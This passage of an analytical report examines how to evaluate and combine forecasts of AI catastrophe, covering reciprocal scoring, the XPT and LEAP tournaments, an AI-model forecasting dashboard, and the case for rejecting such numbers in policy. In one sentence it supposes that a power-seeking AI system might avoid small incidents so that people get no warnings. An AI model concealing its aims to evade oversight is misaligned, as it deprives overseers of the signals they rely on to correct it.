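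There are several reasons to doubt that. Five people are very few. Superforecasters had better reciprocal scores than experts only because they predicted other superforecasters better, and the two groups predicted experts about equally well. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters may simply know each other's views, since they are a small social group who have often discussed forecasts together.

Low estimates could also go with good scores because of how squared error works. People tend to assume that others think as they do. Suppose the median to predict is 3%. Someone who believes 50% and expects others to agree misses by 47 points, for a squared error of 2,209. Someone who believes 0.0001% and also expects others to agree misses by 3 points, for a squared error of 9. The second person scores far better, even though their prediction was off by a factor of 30,000 and the first person's by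 a factor of about 17. Scoring by ratios would reverse the ranking.

Karger and colleagues (2022) call scores based on other people's opinions a "silver standard" and say they deserve credibility only if they prove useful, for example by predicting real outcomes. The XPT's resolved questions are not encouraging. Participants with better reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of the risk, but participants who were more accurate about real events didn't. If reciprocal scores were a good substitute for accuracy, the two results should be more alike.

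### How LEAP confused a vote with a probability

People can easily misread a question about other people's opinions, as LEAP's first report shows. It presented 23% as the average expert's probability of rapid AI progress, but the figure was the share of the panel that the average expert expected to choose the rapid scenario in 2030.

A forecaster's predicted share of the vote can differ greatly from the probability she gives the event. She might think rapid progress has a 50% chance of happening, and that 46% of the panel would recognise it if it did and nobody would if it didn't. Her expected share would then be 0.5 × 46% = 23%, although her probability is 50%. FRI has since corrected the wording, but the experts' probability remains unknown.

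### Learning from smaller disasters

Researchers can score forecasts of smaller AI disasters against real events. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, sees this as an advantage because such losses are observable and we might learn something about larger ones from them. Records of these smaller disasters may also improve soon. *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Harvard Gazette, 2026) describes a Harvard study of AI-enabled terrorism that counts attacks with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Some frontier AI laws use similar thresholds to define critical incidents.

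Most definitions let an event qualify through either deaths or money, and they set very different exchange rates between the two:

| Source | Deaths | Damage | Damage per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP's smaller AI disaster | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| Harvard study of AI-enabled terrorism | 50, including serious injuries | $1 billion | $20 million |
| FRI's AI forecasting dashboard, one of its thresholds | 100,000 | $220 billion | $2.2 million |
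| MIT's panel of 272 experts | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

The MIT panel would count a software failure that cost $100 billion and killed nobody as a catastrophe, but such a failure would provide almost no evidence about whether AI could kill a tenth of humanity. An analyst who scores these forecasts should therefore record which threshold an event crossed.

The MIT panel's forecasts run to 2030, so they will be among the first that researchers can score. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports the researchers' warning not to combine the 24 risks into one figure, since the categories overlap. The overlap also weakens the test, because if the same event would cause every kind of harm, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be as low as the highest single estimate, 21.5%. In that case, the panel would have expected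 no catastrophe by 2030.

Forecasts of rarer disasters take far longer to test. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The study, by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked about 2028, so the outcome will be known soon after. But one year without such an epidemic would favour 0.3% over 1.5% by only 0.997 ÷ 0.985, or about 1.01 to 1. It would take nearly 250 such years to reach 20 to 1.

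The specialists' forecasts of the models' abilities were much easier to score. A model matched the virologists years earlier than the specialists had expected. They underestimated the speed of AI progress, but this doesn't show whether they were right that such a model would raise the risk fivefold.

### From small disasters to extinction

Smaller disasters are evidence about extinction risk only if they have similar causes. A terrorist using a chatbot to make a poison would be some evidence about the risk of AI-assisted pandemics, but little evidence about the risk of AI systems seizing power. A capable system seeking power might also avoid causing small incidents, because people would treat them as warnings.

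The relationship between small and large disasters also has to hold far beyond anything we have observed. Suppose AI disasters become *k* times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths. LEAP's threshold of 830 million deaths is 830,000 times larger than a disaster that kills 1,000 people, or about 5.9 tenfold steps. The share of 1,000-death disasters that grow that large is then

1 ÷ *k*^5.9

which is one in 60 if *k* is 2 and one in 830,000 if *k* is 10. Researchers would need records of many deadly AI incidents to estimate *k*, and even then it might change at larger sizes. An early disaster could lead governments to impose protections that make large ones less likely. Extinction adds the further difficulty of killing people in remote places.

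Finally, the groups have to disagree about the smaller events. They hardly disagree about LEAP's smaller disaster, for which the median forecasts were 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. If it happens by the end of 2050, the result will favour the superforecasters by about 1.1 to 1. A more useful approach would be to ask both groups about disasters that kill 1,000, 100,000 and 10 million people, and find the smallest one on which their forecasts clearly differ. That would be the earliest informative test of which group is right about how large AI disasters can get.

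### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

On 11 September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts by AI models. It reports the median forecast of the four eligible models that score highest on Epoch AI's capabilities index, with at most one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic.

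The models forecast catastrophes over periods from six months to the end of the century, as well as smaller losses and the chance that AI disempowers humanity. FRI compared some of their answers with those of LEAP's experts, who had answered similar questions a few months earlier:

| Event that kills at least 10% of humanity | AIRO | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
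| From any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| From any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

Subtracting the AI figure from the total gives a rough estimate of each group's forecast for all other risks. By 2050 this remainder is 2.5 points for the models and 2.2 for the experts, so nearly all of the gap between their totals comes from AI.

The models' estimates for AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), a spread the median doesn't show. The figures can also change quickly, so anyone who quotes the dashboard should include the date. In October, Harford gave AIRO's estimate for 2050 as less than 5%.

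FRI also asked the models to assume faster progress than they had forecast. When each model assumed that the capabilities index would reach the 75th percentile of that model's forecast for March 2027, the estimated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose from 0.47% to roughly 0.67%.

### Are AI systems good forecasters?

Many early claims that AI had matched the best human forecasters relied on back-testing, which means asking a model about events that have already happened. The answer may be in the model's training data, or the model may find it on a web page updated after the event. Instructing the model to ignore this information doesn't reliably work.

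The scoring can also favour the AI system. Phan and colleagues tested a system on 177 old Metaculus questions and reported a Brier score of 0.0934, compared with 0.0952 for the human crowd. But they had adjusted the system's probabilities, but not the crowd's, to improve calibration. Without the adjustment, the system scored 0.0999, which is worse than the crowd's score.

Live tournaments avoid these problems because nobody knows the answers yet. Metaculus's team of top human forecasters beat a team of the best bots in all four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025. But Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans both on ForecastBench and in the Metaculus Cup. He puts general-purpose models, the kind AIRO uses, about six months behind.

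This is good evidence of skill on ordinary questions, so the objections to back-testing are no longer decisive. But the models' record, like the superforecasters', comes from questions that resolve within months, few of them about disasters. FRI also found in about 2025 that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one thing is if another happens. And they underestimate AI progress, as people do. In summer 2026, Alexander writes, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. AIRO's models give a catastrophe a higher probability if progress is fast, so underestimating progress may make their estimates too low by their own reasoning.

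FRI is now testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can replay the same position many times, or change one thing and see what difference it makes. With enough replays, they could measure the true probability of an event that happens once in a thousand games, which nobody can do for human history. The test could show whether a forecaster can distinguish a 0.1% probability from a 1% probability, but not whether that skill carries over to forecasting AI catastrophe.

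Researchers can also check whether a forecaster's answers are consistent with one another before the outcome is known. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future (2025)* applies such checks to AI systems' long-term predictions. AIRO's estimates pass the simplest check, since the probability of catastrophe never falls as the period gets longer. They also imply a steep rise in risk, from 0.01% over the next 12 months to an average of about 0.14% a year from then to 2030. That is possible, but a human forecaster who gave those answers would have to explain what changes after the first year. These checks can reveal bad forecasts, but passing them doesn't show that a forecast is good, because someone who answered zero to every question would also pass.

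### Do the models just repeat what people say?

AI models learn from text that includes thousands of human opinions about p(doom), so their estimates may not be independent evidence. The 241 models that answered AI Impacts' question put the risk at 10%, the same as the median researcher in December 2024. Most of them probably couldn't have copied the researchers' result, since AI Impacts published it only in September 2026, but 10% was already a popular answer.

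AIRO's models give an estimate for 2050 three times as high as that of LEAP's experts, so they aren't simply repeating it. They could still be blending LEAP's figure with the higher ones in interviews and social media posts. The models disagree with each other, but that doesn't rule out blending, since companies train their models differently even when the underlying text is similar. Those companies also have a stake in the answer, and two of them made all four of AIRO's original models.

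Agreement between human and AI forecasters can therefore look more reassuring than it is. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked two AI forecasters how likely Americans were to catch half as many respiratory infections by 2040. They gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Alexander was pleased with the match, though he acknowledged that the ideal check would be to wait until 2040. As with reciprocal scoring, all three could have relied on the same evidence and made the same mistake.

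A better test would be to train one model on ordinary text and another on the same text with all estimates of AI risk removed. If the second model gave a similar estimate, that estimate would have come from other evidence. Researchers could also back-test a model trained only on text from before 1990. They could score its 25-year forecasts immediately, provided that the training text contained no later information. This would be the first large test of any forecaster's long-range accuracy, though it would still include no extinctions.

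### What 2030 can settle

The XPT questions that resolve in 2030 will provide the tournament's first results over eight years rather than two or three, and some will help show which forecasters understood the pace of AI progress. The question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has said that AGI exists will also test how well forecasters predicted his judgement.

The questions about catastrophe will provide very little evidence about which group forecasts better unless a catastrophe happens. An AI catastrophe by 2030 would favour the experts over the superforecasters by 35 to 1, but the absence of one would barely favour the superforecasters. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to pay forecasters for predicting it correctly.

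The 2030 results could be more useful for testing reciprocal scoring itself. FRI can check whether participants with high reciprocal scores on the long-range questions were also better at predicting real events eight years ahead. If they weren't, there would be much less reason to give extra weight to the best scorers' low estimates.

The most informative questions for judging forecasters will be those where the typical forecast was badly wrong, as it was for AI's progress in mathematics, because a forecaster could be accurate on them only by disagreeing with most of the others. Questions the crowd got right won't help much, since someone who only copied the crowd would also do well on them.

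## Should an analyst pick one source, combine them or use none?

An analyst assessing the risk of AI catastrophe can defer to one group, combine the groups' estimates, or use the whole range of estimates in her calculation. She can also refuse to use such numbers. Each option has defenders, and the best choice depends a good deal on the decision she has to make.

### Deferring to one group

Karger won't say which group to trust. When Rodriguez asked him on the 80,000 Hours podcast which group he had favoured before seeing the XPT's results, he replied that he already held fairly strong views about the risks and that the tournament hadn't changed them much. He said superforecasters have a record of accuracy in ordinary times, but the experts may be the better guide if AI is changing the world so fast that only people at the frontier can follow it.

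He also warned against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups' medians. People may be bad at telling tiny probabilities apart, in which case both medians could be too high. Or the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the risks to spend 50 hours on a tournament, which would make the experts' median too low.

Rodriguez would have trusted the superforecasters before the tournament, but when their estimates came out lower than hers, she wanted to give the experts more weight. This made her suspicious of her own judgement. An analyst can avoid this problem by choosing weights before looking at the estimates. An analyst who has already seen them can ask whether they would still favour the same group if the two groups had swapped answers.

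In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024, reissued October 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor oppose using any of these estimates in policy, but say that anyone who does use one should prefer the superforecasters'. They argue that trained forecasters do better than specialists. The evidence for that is weaker than they suggest, since fair comparisons show only a small advantage, and AI experts have predicted AI progress better than superforecasters have.

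Other writers doubt that an outsider should defer to anyone. In September 2026 Hanania wrote that people can usually trust an expert consensus, but that AI researchers don't have one. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggests judging experts by how hard their task is and how well they have done it before. Passengers have good reason to trust pilots, who land planes safely all the time, while professional stock pickers do no better than chance. No group has a record on AI catastrophe comparable to that of pilots.

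Marginal Revolution's *Who are the real AI experts?* (2023) traces the dispute to differing assumptions, such as how easily future AI systems could coordinate and how much good regulation would do. It asks who has the expertise to judge which assumptions are realistic. No profession obviously does, so an analyst who picks one group's estimate is largely picking that group's assumptions.

The website for a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think AI is likely to kill everyone, tells readers to judge the arguments for themselves. Its page *But experts don't all agree about the risks* says that the lack of consensus should worry people rather than reassure them. That seems right, but judging the arguments won't settle much. The participants in FRI's 2023 adversarial collaboration spent eight weeks doing so and ended almost as far apart as they began. A reader who does the same will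 probably end up with one more estimate to consider alongside the others.

### Combining three estimates

The XPT medians for AI extinction by 2100 are 0.38% and 3%, and the bottom of Hubinger's range for a single decade is 10%. These are not estimates of the same event, but treating them as if they were shows how the methods differ.

The median is 3% and the arithmetic mean is 4.5%. A third method takes the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

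(0.0038 × 0.0309 × 0.1111)^(1/3) ≈ 0.0236

Odds of 0.0236 correspond to a probability of 2.3%. Finally, an analyst can give the sources different weights, such as 60% for superforecasters, 30% for AI experts and 10% for insiders:

0.6 × 0.38% + 0.3 × 3% + 0.1 × 10% ≈ 2.1%

The insiders' estimate accounts for nearly half of this total with only a tenth of the weight, while the superforecasters' accounts for about a ninth. An analyst who chose these weights because she mostly trusts the superforecasters would still get an answer more than five times theirs. Moving another 10 points of weight from the superforecasters to the insiders would raise the total to 3.1%.

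The methods also react very differently to an extreme answer:

| Method | Original estimates | If the lowest were one in a million | If the highest were 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Arithmetic mean | 4.5% | 4.3% | 34% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.3% | 0.15% | 18% |
| Weighted mean (60/30/10) | 2.1% | 1.9% | 11% |

The arithmetic mean is the right method for someone who thinks that one of the three sources is correct but has no idea which. Each source then has a one-third chance of being right, so the overall probability is the average of the three. The arithmetic mean also suits calculations of expected loss, because expected loss is proportional to probability. The policy in this report's first example, which removed a tenth of the risk, saved an expected 3, 24 or 80 million lives depending on the source. Those figures average 36 million, the same result as using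 the mean probability of 4.5%. Using 2.3% instead would give 18 million, half the expected benefit.

The geometric mean makes more sense than the arithmetic mean if all three sources read the same evidence and each is as likely to double the true odds as to halve them. Such errors tend to cancel when the analyst multiplies the odds, whereas the arithmetic mean gives too much weight to whoever estimated too high.

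In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay for a Future Fund competition, Bates argues that "means are misleading" when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. The essay's best estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI is about 1.6%, and it concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%. In a forum discussion of the essay, Bates accepted that there was also a reasonable argument for using simple means.

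There is still a reason to combine the estimates into one probability, because a small chance that the risk is high can greatly raise the overall risk. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.5% and a 10% chance that it is 40%. The risk is probably tiny, but the overall chance of catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 40%, or about 4.5%, and a government has to plan for that. Bates's range is more useful for deciding how much to spend on finding out whether the risk is high or low.

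A median is helpful when some answers might be mistakes or provocations, since it isn't affected by how extreme they are. With only three sources, though, it is just the middle estimate. The median of 0.38%, 3% and 10% is the AI experts' 3%, so an analyst who reports it has deferred to them without saying so.

An analyst who averages the groups' medians is also choosing to use medians rather than means within each group. If the XPT experts' estimates of AI extinction by 2100 were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 100%, roughly as Hanania describes them, their median would be about 3% but their arithmetic mean would be 14.5%. Replacing the experts' 3% with 14.5% would raise the mean of the three groups from 4.5% to 8.3%. So an analyst who averages between groups because any of them could be right should explain why she doesn't average the individual estimates within each group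 for the same reason. She might reasonably say that individual answers near 100% are more likely to be overconfident than a group's median is.

### Do three sources count as three?

All of these methods give an answer between the lowest and highest estimates, but the correct answer could lie outside that range if each source had separate evidence. If all three had started at 1% and then moved on evidence the others lacked, the superforecasters' evidence would have multiplied the odds by 0.38, the experts' by 3 and the insiders' by 11. Together these factors multiply the odds by almost 13 and raise the probability from 1% to 11%, which is higher than any of the three estimates. If all three had started at 10%, the same estimates would imply a probability of about 0.1%, which is lower than any of them.

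Neither result is believable, because the groups have read many of the same arguments and seen many of the same models. The three sources therefore count as fewer than three independent ones. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, they would count as 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.5), or 1.5 independent sources.

Overlap between sources also affects their weights. AI experts and insiders overlap, so an analyst might treat them as one source with an average of 6.5%. Averaging that with the superforecasters' 0.38% gives 3.4%, rather than the 4.5% she would get by counting the three groups separately. Without this correction, she could raise the mean to 7.9% and the median to 10% by adding five more insiders who had heard the same things and also said 10%. AI forecasters aren't a full extra source either, because they were trained on text that includes the other groups' opinions.

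### Carrying the whole range through

Karger would rather analysts run their calculations twice, once with 0.3% and once with 3%. If the conclusion stays the same, they don't need to know which group is right, but if it changes, they should be less confident in it. Rodriguez had recently interviewed Matt Clancy about whether faster scientific progress is good for the world, and Clancy's results depended heavily on whose forecasts he used. Karger thought showing how much the results depend on the forecasts was the most useful thing anyone could do with the numbers.

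An analyst can go further by working out the probability at which her decision would change:

Break-even probability = lives the policy costs ÷ (share of the risk it removes × population)

For the long pause in this report's first section, which led to 10 million deaths and removed a tenth of the risk, the break-even probability is 10 million ÷ (0.1 × 8 billion), or 1.25%. The median, both means and the weighted mean are all above that, so the pause is justified whichever of them the analyst uses. Her decision depends only on whether she combines the sources or defers to the superforecasters. If the pause led to 28 million deaths, the break-even probability would be 3.5%, and only the arithmetic mean would be high enough to justify the pause.

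She can also compare the break-even figure with the spread of answers inside each group. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that three-quarters of superforecasters in the XPT put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 at 1% or less, so at least that many would have to reject the pause. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%, so at least a quarter of the experts would reject it too. An analyst who looked only at the experts' 3% median would miss this.

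Knowing which estimate is right can matter less than the disagreement suggests. If each of the three estimates has a one-third chance of being correct, the pause saves about 26 million lives on average, after subtracting the 10 million it loses. Someone who knew the correct estimate would pause at 3% or 10% but not at 0.38%, which would raise the average by about 2.3 million lives, to 28 million. A long delay to find out which estimate is correct could easily lose more lives than that.

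In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) points out that policymakers don't have to ask experts for probabilities and promotes other tools for handling uncertainty. Under minimax regret, a well-known rule, an analyst chooses the option whose worst mistake is least bad, without having to weight the sources. Pausing would lose a net 7 million lives if the risk is 0.38%, while not pausing would give up a net gain of 70 million if the risk is 10%, so the rule favours the pause.

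But this rule gives the most extreme estimate a great deal of influence. Including Kokotajlo's 80% would raise the possible regret from not pausing to 630 million lives, while leaving out every estimate above 2% would reverse the recommendation. An analyst who uses the rule doesn't have to choose weights, but she still has to decide which estimates to include.

### The case for rejecting the numbers

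Narayanan and Kapoor start from the principle that a government has to justify restrictions on people's freedom in terms that reasonable people can accept. If it stops companies from releasing AI models openly, for example, it should be able to explain the probability that led to that decision.

They see three ways to justify a probability. One is induction, which relies on similar past events. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The blogger titotal adds in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extending the trend in deaths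 caused by AI so far would probably give a very low risk of extinction, but that estimate would apply only to today's technology.

A deductive estimate relies on a theory. For example, astronomers have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use the relationship between size and frequency to estimate how often large ones happen. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI companies and governments will behave.

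That leaves subjective estimates, which require trust in the forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record can't justify that trust for rare events. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that to be 95% sure the first would score better, we would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts from each with a logarithmic score, and a trillion with the Brier score.

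Those figures are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, most of them about ordinary events, so luck swamps the small difference in skill. Suppose instead that both answered the same questions, all about events with a probability below 1%. With the logarithmic score, the better forecaster's average advantage per question would be about 0.0025, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. The number of questions needed for 95% confidence would then be roughly

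(1.645 × 0.05 ÷ 0.0025)² ≈ 1,100

That tournament would be very big, but not impossible. Their other objection is harder to answer. A good record of predicting elections is no reason to trust someone's prediction that aliens will land next year, and skill at predicting other rare events might not carry over to AI either.

They also suspect that scoring rules raise estimates. A logarithmic score penalizes underestimates of rare events so heavily that an unsure forecaster may prefer to report the top of her range. But they say in a footnote that such a forecaster would report the mean of her range. The mean is the correct probability for a one-off event, so this incentive shouldn't inflate the estimates.

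They conclude that governments shouldn't restrict AI development based on these numbers and should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. But they think forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects can be useful, because those events are less unusual and forecasters can build a track record on them.

Harford is sceptical for a different reason. He thinks even an accurate number can leave out what matters. He retells a story about a mainframe maker that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. The forecast might have been perfect, but the company hadn't considered whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Similarly, two people who both put the risk of catastrophe at 3% will want different policies if one fears terrorists with AI-designed viruses and the other fears AI seizing power. However, the company still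 needed a rough estimate of demand, so the story is a reason to ask for more information alongside a number, not to do without one.

An analyst can also reject the numbers and still take the warning seriously. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* likens the Silicon Valley habit of trading such probabilities to a late-night argument in a student dormitory. But it still concludes from insiders' accounts that developers are rapidly improving a technology that often does things they didn't intend. People can check that conclusion without agreeing on a percentage.

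### Does every decision imply a probability?

The usual reply to using none is that nobody can avoid probabilities, because every decision implies one. Shapira defends his 50% estimate this way in *14-Year-Old Forecaster Challenges My P(Doom)*, an August 2026 episode of his podcast. His guest objected that there were no similar events on which to base a starting estimate. Shapira answered that people could say that about anything.

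Under the break-even formula, a minister who rejects the 10-million-life pause is acting as if she put the risk below 1.25%, even if she has never named a figure. If the true risk is 3%, her decision leads to 14 million more expected deaths than the pause would.

The same reasoning exposes a weakness in Narayanan and Kapoor's advice. An emergency plan for shutting down a dangerous AI system costs money and achieves nothing if the risk is negligible, so a government that strictly followed their rule would reject it, just as it would if it thought the risk was zero. They argue that people who want to restrict freedom should have to prove their case, which is a fair standard for a ban, but merely having an emergency plan restricts hardly anyone.

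Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, asked why governments shouldn't also check that their policies would work well if the risk turned out to be high. He also noted that Narayanan and Kapoor say restrictions on AI are likely to *increase* the risk of extinction, which is itself a judgement about probability. Their confidence may come from their broader argument, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies. They may be right, but a reader can agree that every p(doom) is a guess without accepting this separate argument, and can still doubt that restrictions would backfire.

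The reply shows only that the minister's decision is consistent with a probability below 1.25%, which could be 1% or one in a billion. She may also reject the pause for other reasons. She might believe that the risk is 3% but that a government shouldn't let 10 million people die because of a guess, or she might doubt that the pause would work.

Doubts about whether a policy would work can matter as much as the choice of source. If the pause might remove anything from 1% to 20% of the risk, the break-even probability ranges from 12.5% down to 0.6%, so knowing that the risk was exactly 3% wouldn't tell the minister whether to pause.

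A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised another problem with an example about asteroids. If everyone expects engineers to deflect any asteroid that threatens the Earth, the chance of a deadly impact is close to zero. Cancelling the deflection programme for that reason would be absurd, because it would raise the risk. The formula therefore needs the risk that would exist *without* the policy, while most published estimates already include the effect of whatever the forecaster expects governments to do. A forecaster can estimate the risk with and without a particular law, although the reader thought it hopeless to look for such a baseline in AI, since companies already try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product. An analyst should ask what policies the forecaster had in mind before putting 0.38%, 3% or 10% into the formula.

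Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is a good reason for a government not to defend a burdensome restriction by quoting someone's p(doom), but it doesn't support acting as if the risk were zero.

### Decisions that don't depend on the source

One sceptic in FRI's 2023 study considered even a 1% risk high. A commenter on Hanania's article similarly argued that the risk needs to be cut by a few orders of magnitude whether it is 2% or 17%. By that reasoning, the response would also be the same at 1% and 25%.

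This holds for measures whose break-even probability is below 1%. Suppose a $100 billion programme cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. A government that valued each life at $10 million would break even at a risk of about one in 80,000. Even if it valued a life at only $100,000, it would break even at 0.125%, which is below the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. The few superforecasters who put the risk below one in five million would still object, but the programme would be worth its cost at each group's typical estimate.

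In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) reasons similarly about how to spend his own time. He agreed to advise the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute even though he isn't an expert and was less worried than its founder, Jacob Tsimerman. He did so because the stakes were high and he didn't know how worried he ought to be. If mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, he writes, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

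Gowers's calculation depends indirectly on an estimate of the total risk. To save eight million lives, mathematicians would have to lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. That is a hundredth of the total if the risk is 10%, but more than a quarter of it if the risk is 0.38%, which is a lot to expect from one institute. His decision is still easy to defend at the lower figure, because advising an institute takes little effort and even a thousandth of the benefit would be 8,000 lives.

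Estimates of 1% and 25% call for different responses when a policy's break-even probability lies between them. If a pause led to 80 million deaths and removed a tenth of the risk, it would save an expected 8 million lives at 1% and 200 million at 25%. The two estimates also call for different responses when a government has to divide a fixed budget. XPT superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100. If money for prevention worked equally well against both dangers, a government that gave AI a 1% chance of doing the same would spend more on preventing nuclear war, and one that gave it a 25% chance would spend more on preventing an AI catastrophe.
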